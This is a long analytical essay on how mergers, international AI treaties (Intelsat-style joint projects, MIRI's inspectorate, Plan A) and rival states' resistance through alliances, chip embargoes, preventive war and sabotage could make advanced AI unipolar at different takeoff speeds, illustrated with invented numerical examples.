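Suppose five developers hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of the computing power used for advanced AI. The largest has 1.2 times as much as its nearest rival. If the two largest merge, the new company has 55%, which is 2.75 times as much as the next developer and more than all the others combined.

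Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. They normally apply it to market shares, but the arithmetic is the same for computing power:

| Who merges | Largest share | Ratio to the next developer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 1.2 | 2,250 |
| The two largest | 55% | 2.75 | 3,750 |
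| The three smallest | 45% | 1.5 | 3,550 |
| The two largest, then the three smallest | 55% | 1.2 | 5,050 |

The index is a poor guide to dominance. It rises almost as much when the three smallest companies merge as when the two largest do, but the company formed by the three smallest has a much smaller lead. If the two largest merge and the three smallest merge in response, the index is higher than after either merger alone, but the leader's advantage falls back to about 1.2.

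A lasting advantage in computing power can produce a large capability gap without a fast takeoff. Suppose two developers start with equally capable AI and don't copy each other. Suppose also that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, and that the smaller developer's AI doubles in capability every year. After five years, a larger developer with 1.2 times the computing power would have AI 1.4 times as capable as the smaller developer's, and one with 2.75 times the computing power would have AI almost ten times as capable.

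A merger can also immediately lengthen the leader's lead, even if nobody's AI improves. If the leader is one month ahead of the second developer and six months ahead of the third, merging with the second puts it six months ahead of its nearest rival.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the best-known merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

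The clause doesn't mention a merger, despite its usual name. It also doesn't define "assisting", which could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and chips. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause as being about helping others "to advance safety instead of racing with them", which suggests the narrower meaning.

The Charter doesn't appoint anyone to judge whether a rival is close enough and has the right values, so OpenAI would presumably decide for itself. If it gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 65% chance, it could argue that the rival wasn't ahead. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and set no penalty for breaking the promise, so a rival would probably struggle to enforce it.

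The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the new principles that OpenAI's chief executive published that April do not include this promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on safety before continuing its work, but he neither mentions the Charter nor withdraws it. The promise therefore formally stands, though it is less clear that OpenAI would keep it. Helping the leading project could conflict with Altman's first principle, which is to resist the concentration of power, and with a similar commitment in the Charter.

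### Whether such a promise would reduce racing

The reason OpenAI gave in its Charter was that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left too little time for safety. If the leader is three months ahead of the second developer and nine months ahead of the third, it can pause for only three months before someone catches up. If the second developer stops competing, the leader can pause for nine months, and the second developer's researchers may help with the safety work.

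Whether the follower would rather assist than race depends largely on what it thinks of the leader. In an invented example, the follower values its own victory at 100, the leader's victory at v, and a catastrophe at 0. If it races, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and if there is no catastrophe, it has a 40% chance of winning. If it assists, the leader wins unless there is a catastrophe, and the risk of that falls to 5%. The two choices are then worth:

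Racing: 0.8 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × v)

Assisting: 0.95 × v

A follower does better by assisting if v, the value it places on the leader's victory, is above about 68. A follower that values the leader's victory at 80 would assist, but one that values it at 50 would race, even though racing makes a catastrophe four times as likely. The clause is therefore most likely to work between developers that already trust each other's values, who are probably not the ones whose race is most dangerous.

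Investors may object to a deal even if the managers agree. In a merger, investors could receive shares in the new company, but they might get nothing for a promise to stop competing. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it capped shareholders' returns to weaken the incentive to take catastrophic risks for profit. The sums involved have since become very large. *SpaceX, Tesla Eye December Merger Deal, And More Rumors* (Barbarino, 2026) mentions a report that one venture capital firm was about to earn $7 billion from Anthropic's stock-market listing.

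The promise could also encourage racing at an earlier stage, because whoever is ahead near the end gets everyone else's help.

### The talks between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic briefly discussed a merger in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The most detailed account is in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the sworn testimony of an OpenAI co-founder who was on the board at the time. Sutskever said the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He thought it came up on Saturday 18 November.

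Sutskever didn't know whether Anthropic had approached Helen Toner, another board member, or she had approached Anthropic. According to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, the board approached Anthropic. Palazzolo writes in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the approach was part of an attempt to persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to replace Altman. Drew notes in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Amodei and his sister Daniela had both left senior roles at OpenAI in 2020.

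Both Amodeis joined a call with the board. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited about the idea but also raised practical difficulties, which ended the talks after an "extremely brief" discussion. He couldn't say what the difficulties were. The Marketing AI Institute guesses that they involved agreements with investors, but this part of his testimony doesn't confirm that.

Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more supportive. Toner publicly disputed his account, according to the Marketing AI Institute. At a trial in 2026, she testified that making Amodei chief executive had been "an option worth considering", as AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* reports.

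The talks are weak evidence about whether a merge-and-assist clause would work, because the board was looking for new leadership, not responding to a rival close to AGI. OpenAI also had the best model at the time, so the merger would have put the leader under the follower's management. Still, a boardroom crisis was enough to prompt the proposal, without any sudden advance in AI. The merged company might also have lost many of its staff, since executives told OpenAI's board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return.

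### What competition law allows

A promise to stop competing could also be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing protections for joint research only partly cover it.

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), supported him. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.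 According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged harm is to paying subscribers. The lawsuit doesn't establish that the companies had an agreement, or that a slowdown would be unlawful.

Developers have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that established companies want protection from competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the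 three companies had already been cooperating on safety for several weeks. The law therefore seems to give developers more room to help rivals with safety than to stop competing with them.

After a full merger, two developers can slow down without making an agreement between competitors. But regulators would first have to accept the permanent loss of competition between them, and a deal between global companies may need approval in several jurisdictions. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission has overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years.

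### The deals of 2025 and 2026

None of the main deals of these two years joined two frontier developers:

| Deal | Completed | What it combined |
|---|---|---|
| X and xAI | 2025 | A social network and an AI developer |
| Nvidia and Groq | Agreed in December 2025 | A chip company and a smaller rival's chips and staff |
| SpaceX and xAI | February 2026 | A rocket company and an AI developer |
| SpaceX and Cursor | August 2026 | An AI developer and a maker of coding tools |
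| Nvidia and Hugging Face | Expected in early to mid-2027 | A chip company and a platform for sharing models |

SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, 2026). That figure doesn't measure the company's position in AI, because most of the value came from SpaceX and the deal didn't remove any of xAI's competitors.

SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor is the closest example of a merger between two AI developers. Cursor was working on its own models but still relied mainly on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. Cursor gained access to SpaceX's chips. xAI gained engineers, after losing dozens of its own, and a business with more than 3,000 customers that each paid at least $100,000 a year. Staff can leave, though, and all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left xAI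 by then, as Engadget's *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* reports.

A deal like this may reduce concentration if it helps a trailing developer catch up. In the earlier example, if the fourth developer added enough new chips to match the second, the leader would still have 1.2 times as much computing power as its nearest rivals, but the index would fall slightly, to about 2,190.

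Nvidia's deals raise a different concern because it supplies many competing AI developers. The Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* adds that officials have considered whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its other hardware. A supplier with that much influence could help decide which developer leads, even without building the best AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are still separate actors, although Nvidia backs both.

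SpaceX and Tesla might announce a merger as early as December 2026, according to Barbarino. Tesla's factories could help SpaceX turn better AI into economic or military power, though the merger wouldn't remove a leading AI developer.

### How takeoff speed affects mergers

A merger can be quick if the same person controls both companies. SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on the day it was announced, according to public records cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor took two months from signing to completion, according to Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor*. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, and it expects to need four to ten months to complete the purchase.

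A merger of two leading rivals would probably face a longer review than any of these. If takeoff lasts only a few months, a merger that the companies start negotiating during takeoff will probably come too late, unless a government orders it or AI systems strike a bargain with each other.

But companies can start working together before a merger is complete. SpaceX and Cursor released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, a month before their deal closed. A follower could also rent its chips to the leader without merging, much as SpaceX already sells computing power to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's clause could also save time, because its typical trigger depends on when AGI is likely to arrive, not on how fast takeoff is afterwards. If developers saw AGI coming, they could agree on terms up to two years in advance.

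A fast takeoff may also make followers more willing to join a leader that is visibly pulling ahead. In the example of racing and assisting, suppose the follower's chance of winning the race falls from 40% to 10%. It now prefers to assist if it values the leader's victory at more than about 35, instead of 68. The follower that valued it at 50 would switch from racing to assisting.

The leader, however, has less reason to want the follower's chips. If the two largest developers in the first example merge, the leader's computing power rises by a factor of 1.83. If its AI doubles in capability every year, better AI alone would increase its total AI work by as much in about ten and a half months. If capability doubles every week, that would take six days. The leader might still want to remove a rival that could copy or attack it, but the added computing power is worth much more in a slow takeoff,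 when the companies also have more time to complete a merger.

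## A single AI authority created by international agreement

States can also create a dominant actor by treaty, without anyone winning a race or buying out a rival. Negotiating a treaty takes time, so a slow takeoff might make this route more likely.

### Three designs

In a joint project, several states run one organisation, which is the only one allowed to build the most capable AI. An inspectorate checks that every state stays below a common limit. Under mutual transparency, each state keeps its own AI projects but lets the other states observe them.

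| Design | Who may build the most capable AI | Who makes the rules | Unipolar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | Only the project | Member states, by vote | Yes, if its AI makes it stronger than everyone else together |
| Inspectorate | Nobody, above the limit | A council of states | Only in the sense that one body sets the limits on AI |
| Mutual transparency | Several countries | Each government, for its own companies | No, unless the governments start to act as one |

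A treaty that sets up a joint project doesn't make the outcome unipolar straight away, because other armies could still resist the project until its AI is much stronger than anyone else's. An inspectorate has narrower authority than a joint project. It would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense unless it could also stop states from leaving the treaty, because states that kept their weapons and could leave would remain separate powers.

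States that make decisions together can count as one actor in relation to everyone else. If the United States and China jointly ran an inspectorate, neither would dominate the other, but together they might dominate a country such as India.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried something similar with nuclear energy. In March 1946, a report by advisers to the US government, led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. The authority would also have inspected the safer work it left to individual countries, so it would have combined a joint project with an inspectorate.

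Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to block them. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the controls were working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls afterwards. Under Baruch's version, it would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had a monopoly. It also refused to surrender its veto, since it expected America's allies to outvote it. In December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested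 its first bomb in August 1949.

Soviet leaders had good reason to think they could catch up, partly because their spies had already obtained American designs. A follower that expects to match the leader within a few years has little incentive to accept permanent rules on the leader's terms. The plan failed less than a year and a half after the bombing of Hiroshima, so even a terrible demonstration of a technology's power isn't always enough to produce an agreement.

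### A joint project led by the United States

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) contains the most detailed recent design for a joint project, though Forethought describes it as work in progress that it doesn't plan to continue. The series argues that the first AGI project might become a world government without anyone intending it. The project has to decide whose instructions its AI will follow, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If the project then gained a decisive advantage, the board would decide whether to give power back to others.

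The rules for the board might therefore become the constitution of a world government. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country, because the other members could resist if one government became authoritarian. It thinks including every country would add less, since going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds about one more. The people left out would probably disagree with this count, which makes excluding most of humanity look like a small loss.

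Forethought also wants each country's voting power to be fixed in advance. If votes depended on population, a country could seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Giving every country one vote would avoid this, but about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns these ideas into a proposal called "Intelsat for AGI". The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the production of advanced chips. China could join later. Taiwan would be left out of the founding group because its absence might make China more willing to join.

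Members would agree not to train AI with more than 10^27 operations (single arithmetic steps) outside the project without its approval. Other countries that accepted the limit would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

Votes would depend on shares in the project:

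| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries that follow the rules | 10% |
| For sale to later members and companies | 23% |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as which values to give the AI and when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

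The two-thirds rule might constrain the United States less than it seems. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. It could then pass the two-thirds test alone, and the main check would be the requirement that six founders agree. Forethought's draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

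The proposal also includes physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six founders would have to agree to unlock them. If the United States got round these safeguards after the project built AGI, the outcome would still be unipolar, but the dominant actor would be one country instead of a coalition.

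### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat was an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the network alone but worked with other countries, mainly to win influence in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. Negotiations began after Congress passed a law in August 1962, and the first members signed an interim agreement two years later. Forethought attributes this speed to American urgency, the small number of negotiators, and the decision to postpone the hardest questions.

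The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept it above 50.5% as others joined. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

The United States promised to renegotiate in return for its early control of Intelsat. Talks began in 1969, and a permanent agreement capping the US share of votes at 40% took effect in 1973. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, then lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables. It became a private company in 2001.

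The United States could accept less influence later because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought warns that it may refuse a similar bargain over AI if its lead is expected to grow, which is more likely in a fast takeoff. The AGI proposal would set permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If takeoff lasts a year, the project could have a decisive advantage long before then, and the United States might have little reason to give up control. Forethought leaves open whether the other members could enforce a promise against a country with such an advantage.

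However, America's allies have more leverage over AI than they had over satellites. The United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for chip-making machines and on Taiwan's TSMC for chips. Allies could threaten to withhold these supplies unless they got a share of control. The threat would weaken once the United States had enough chips or could make its own, so allies would do better to make it before takeoff.

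### An inspectorate that limits everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. In November 2025, it published a draft treaty that would stop everyone from building it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations each, and the treaty would stop them from training more on that scale.

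The inspectorate would mainly control hardware, which is easier to find than software. States would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. They would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, which would let a developer build dangerous AI with less computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, also proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

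A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern MIRI's inspectorate by unanimous consent. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change the limits for up to 30 days without the council's approval. Members could leave with 12 months' notice. They could punish violators with sanctions or, as a last resort, force. The inspectorate would have no force of its own, so it could not overpower the United States or China if either decided to ignore it.

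Inspectors would also have a harder job if training needed much less computing power. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader proposed keeping new algorithms secret while American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories. Another asked what would happen if a laboratory discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, since both governments would know about it and either could secretly use it on a small number of chips. Unless both were afraid to use it, the agreement might collapse into the race it was meant to prevent.

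### Transparency between national projects

In "Plan A", the scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, set out the plan's four starting principles in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026): buy time, publish all AI research, spread AI widely, and make the build-up of computing power reversible. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a single global regulator.

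Under Plan A, new AI research would happen only in data centres with inspectors from several countries, and the details of every training run would become public. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this would help more companies in more countries reach the frontier. He wants several countries to have leading AI because if all the leading companies were in one country, its government could nationalise them all at once. If Plan A works, one actor is therefore less likely to dominate advanced AI.

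The paper argues that verification is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. It estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind the public ones.

But a slowdown could make a later takeoff faster. Chips would keep accumulating while the agreement lasted, and Kokotajlo guesses that 100 times as much computing power would make AI progress about ten times as fast. If the agreement then collapsed, a takeoff that would have lasted a year might take about five weeks. To prevent this, each country would be able to destroy the other's new data centres remotely. More crudely, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its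 own in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for saying little about how the two governments would settle disagreements. At one point in the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents shout at and threaten each other until they agree to ban a new training method. The critic doubts that governments would put such valuable data centres at each other's mercy without a better procedure. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a dangerous takeoff had begun. A government might therefore destroy data centres because of a false alarm or an unrelated dispute.

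One of Plan A's authors replied that research transparency would still improve on the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better procedure. A formal council with binding votes might settle disputes more reliably, but would also move the plan closer to a single authority. Another reader warned that the governments carrying out such a plan would always be tempted to change it to give themselves more power. If they agreed to share that power among themselves, an arrangement meant to balance several actors could become joint domination.

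### What the United States and China have agreed

Actual negotiations are much less ambitious. At their September 2026 summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He planned to advance the talks at a meeting in Shenzhen alongside a regional summit on 18–19 November. A day before the summit, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes'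 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

MIRI's suggested path to a treaty includes such a channel in its second stage, after both countries start tracking their own AI chips and research. The path then adds advance notice of major training runs, negotiated limits and joint tests of verification. Bessent described an exchange of information, not limits or inspections, so the talks haven't created anything close to a single authority.

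### Why a slow takeoff gives treaties more time

Negotiating Intelsat's interim agreement took two years, even though the United States was eager and its partners were mostly allies. Rivals can take much longer. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the START treaty, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear weapons, was signed in 1991 after nine years of talks. Governments would also need time to find existing chips, install monitoring equipment and test whether it could catch cheating.

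A fast takeoff could also make an existing treaty useless. Under MIRI's draft, other members would have 12 months to respond to a state's withdrawal. If takeoff lasts three months, a state that gave notice and immediately resumed training could complete it long before the 12 months ended.

A shorter pause might help if countries prepared for it. Forethought's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* proposes that the United States stop advanced AI development for one month when experts judge that an intelligence explosion is beginning. Countries that joined the pause could help draft treaties, with AI assisting the negotiators. A leader could pause without losing its lead if that lead were longer than a month.

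Forethought accepts the objection that this plan helps mainly if takeoff lasts months or a few years. A takeoff of days or weeks might be well under way before delegates arrived, unless countries had agreed beforehand to pause as soon as AI reached the threshold. In a very slow takeoff, ordinary politics might be enough. Delegates could draft rules in a month, but they probably couldn't build a system for checking compliance in that time.

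### Why a sudden scare might matter more

Governments need political will as well as time to reach an agreement. MIRI thinks a crisis or near miss could produce the will for a treaty, as could public pressure or a better understanding of the danger. In a very gradual takeoff, each new model might look only slightly more alarming than the last, so governments might keep postponing action. Forethought wants a formal threshold partly because it would give politicians a clear moment to act even when progress is gradual.

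OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some evidence that accidents affect the chance of an agreement. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate of the chance that governments would adopt Plan A from 15% to 18%, and lowered his estimate for continuing at full speed from 30% to 20%. These are one forecaster's estimates and don't measure how much governments changed their minds. The breach may not have caused the September talks, which came two months later.

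As with mergers, fear of a fast takeoff may make the follower more willing to agree and the leader less willing. The critic of Plan A doubts that China sees itself as a follower that needs rescuing, since it leads in batteries, robots and electricity production. The plan's author replied that if China did catch up in AI, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

A treaty has the best chance if an accident frightens governments years before AI automates its own research, and progress then stays slow enough for them to negotiate. A sudden jump during takeoff might create the same political will but leave too little time to act on it.

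### Whether a slow takeoff makes a unipolar outcome more likely

A slow takeoff could make it more likely that a treaty creates a dominant authority and less likely that someone wins the AI race. The invented probabilities below show how the two effects combine. In this example, inspectorates and transparency agreements prevent anyone from dominating.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
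| States create a joint project that dominates | 2% | 10% |
| States agree on an inspectorate or transparency | 3% | 20% |
| States reach no agreement | 95% | 70% |
| Chance that someone wins the race if there is no agreement | 40% | 10% |
| Total chance of a unipolar outcome | 40% | 17% |

The slow takeoff makes dominance by treaty five times as likely, but the chance that someone dominates by winning the race falls from 38% to 7%. For the total chance of dominance to stay at 40%, the chance of a dominant joint project in a slow takeoff would have to be about 36% instead of 10%, with the chance of the other agreements still at 20%.

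Current evidence makes an effect this large unlikely. Even Plan A gives itself, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance, and it is designed to keep power divided. The United States and China are still discussing how to warn each other about accidents. A slow takeoff would therefore probably make a unipolar outcome less likely overall, but any that did occur would be more likely to come from an agreement. In the example, the share of unipolar outcomes that come from a joint project rises from 5% to 59%.

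## Resistance by rival states: alliances, deterrence and sabotage

States that can't agree on a common authority may still try to stop one of them from dominating. They can join forces, cut off the leader's supplies, sabotage its AI projects or threaten nuclear retaliation. If any of these worked at every takeoff speed, speed might decide who leads in AI but not whether the leader dominates.

### When weaker states join forces

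Alliances against a dominant state have a mixed record. Napoleon's France defeated several European coalitions before a larger one beat it in 1814. In ancient China, the state of Qin's six rivals never stayed united for long, and Qin had conquered them all by 221 BC. An alliance has the best chance if its members recognise the danger early, refuse separate deals with the leader, and are strong enough together to win.

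Suppose the leader has 40% of the world's military resources and three rivals have 25, 20 and 15%. Together the rivals have 1.5 times as much as the leader, so they can hold out unless AI makes the leader's resources more than 1.5 times as effective as theirs. If the leader persuades the smallest rival to stay neutral, that threshold falls to 1.125.

A three-month lead produces a 1.2-fold gap in AI capability when capability doubles every year, and a twofold gap when it doubles every three months. If military strength rose in proportion to capability, the full alliance would survive the smaller gap but not the larger one. If a member dropped out, the alliance would lose even with the smaller gap. Strength probably rises less than proportionally at first, because new weapons take time to build.

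AI may also make it harder for allies to agree that they are in danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Counterbalancing is less likely to work against a coalition than against a single country. Forethought notes that a project run by several governments would have more power behind it and fewer potential opponents.

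### Withholding chips

Weaker states may control something the leader needs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Adam Khoja argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years (Hendrycks and Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025). Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten to withhold essential chip-making components until the leader gave them its model weights. This would give those countries a copy of the AI rather than only a vote on how the leader used it. But if the leading project included all the countries in the supply chain, outsiders would have nothing to withhold.

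A leader under a chip embargo can keep using the chips it already has. If its stock would otherwise double every year, a complete six-month embargo leaves it with about 30% fewer chips than it would have had. That is a serious loss in a slow takeoff. But in a fast takeoff where the leader's AI doubles in capability every month, its existing chips would do 64 times as much useful work by the end of the embargo. Rivals that want to restrain the leader in a fast takeoff would therefore have to act well before it begins.

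Pressure on the supply chain can also help the leader, as American export controls on chips for China show. Such pressure could start a war. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely to turn into a war between China and the United States.

### Why a declining state might attack early

A state that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. The political scientist Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a rival's promises may not prevent this, because a rising state can offer generous terms today but will want to break them if power shifts far and fast enough. The declining state foresees this and attacks first.

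In a simple one-period version, two states dispute something worth 1, and each has a 50% chance of winning a war today. War does 0.15 worth of damage to each state, so the declining state can expect 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 if it fights now.

If the declining state waits, its rival's chance of winning a war rises to 90%. The rival could then get 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 by fighting, so it won't honour any deal that gives it less. That leaves at most 0.25 for the declining state, which does better by attacking now. If the rival's chance rises only to 70%, the rival will settle for 0.55, which leaves up to 0.45 for the declining state and may make waiting better than war.

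In general, a declining state attacks if the coming shift in power is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war, which are 0.30 here. A rival that demanded more in bargaining could provoke an attack at a smaller shift.

The risk of preventive war also depends on whether the declining state can see the shift in power coming. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's result that if a military build-up takes time to have an effect and everyone can see it, the threat of attack deters the rising state from starting one. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what the rival is doing, and there is plenty of uncertainty about AI research.

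### How speed changes the danger of war

A faster takeoff makes the shift in power larger, which gives the follower more reason to attack. It also leaves less time to notice the shift and respond.

The invented example below combines the two effects. The leader is three months ahead throughout. Each side would have an even chance of winning a war today, but their chances will soon depend on the ratio of their AI capabilities. A preventive attack stops working once the leader's AI capability has doubled six times, and the follower needs five months to notice, decide and prepare. War again lowers each side's payoff by 0.15.

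| Doubling time | Fall in the follower's chance of winning | Time before an attack stops working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 points | 6 years | Too little reason to attack |
| 3 months | 17 points | 18 months | Too little reason to attack |
| 1 month | 39 points | 6 months | The follower attacks |
| 1 week | 50 points | 6 weeks | The follower is too late |

War is most likely at an intermediate takeoff speed, where the follower has a reason to attack and enough time to do so. A follower that prepared in advance could also act during the fastest takeoff, and one that feared such a takeoff might attack before it started. But if leads shrank as research accelerated, the shift in power would be smaller, and so would the incentive to attack.

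The follower also has less incentive to attack if it doubts that a takeoff is coming. If capability would double every month in a takeoff, the follower attacks only if it puts the chance of one above about 77%. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely for now. They think such a war would become much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

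Two essays in RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether speed makes war more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that racing itself leads developers to neglect safety and security, and that a state might feel it must strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which states are likely to reduce when they think they are close to winning.

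### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning the incentive to attack into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from covert interference to an open attack on data centres.

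*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this situation may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. To work as deterrence, it needs four premises:

1. Rivals can see a bid for dominance.
2. They can disable the project.
3. They are willing to threaten sabotage and carry it out.
4. The state making the bid believes the threat and stops.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM a state acts before its rival succeeds, rather than threatening to retaliate afterwards as in nuclear deterrence.

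Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could reliably detect a rival's attempt to dominate advanced AI. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are visible but that a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, including at least a dozen in the United States that are developing frontier models.

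Misjudging a rival's progress in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, conclude that it was building superintelligence and attack. Or it might not notice a real breakthrough until it was too late to respond. Closer spying would reduce these errors, but the spies could also steal the leader's research, which would give the leader more reason to keep them out.

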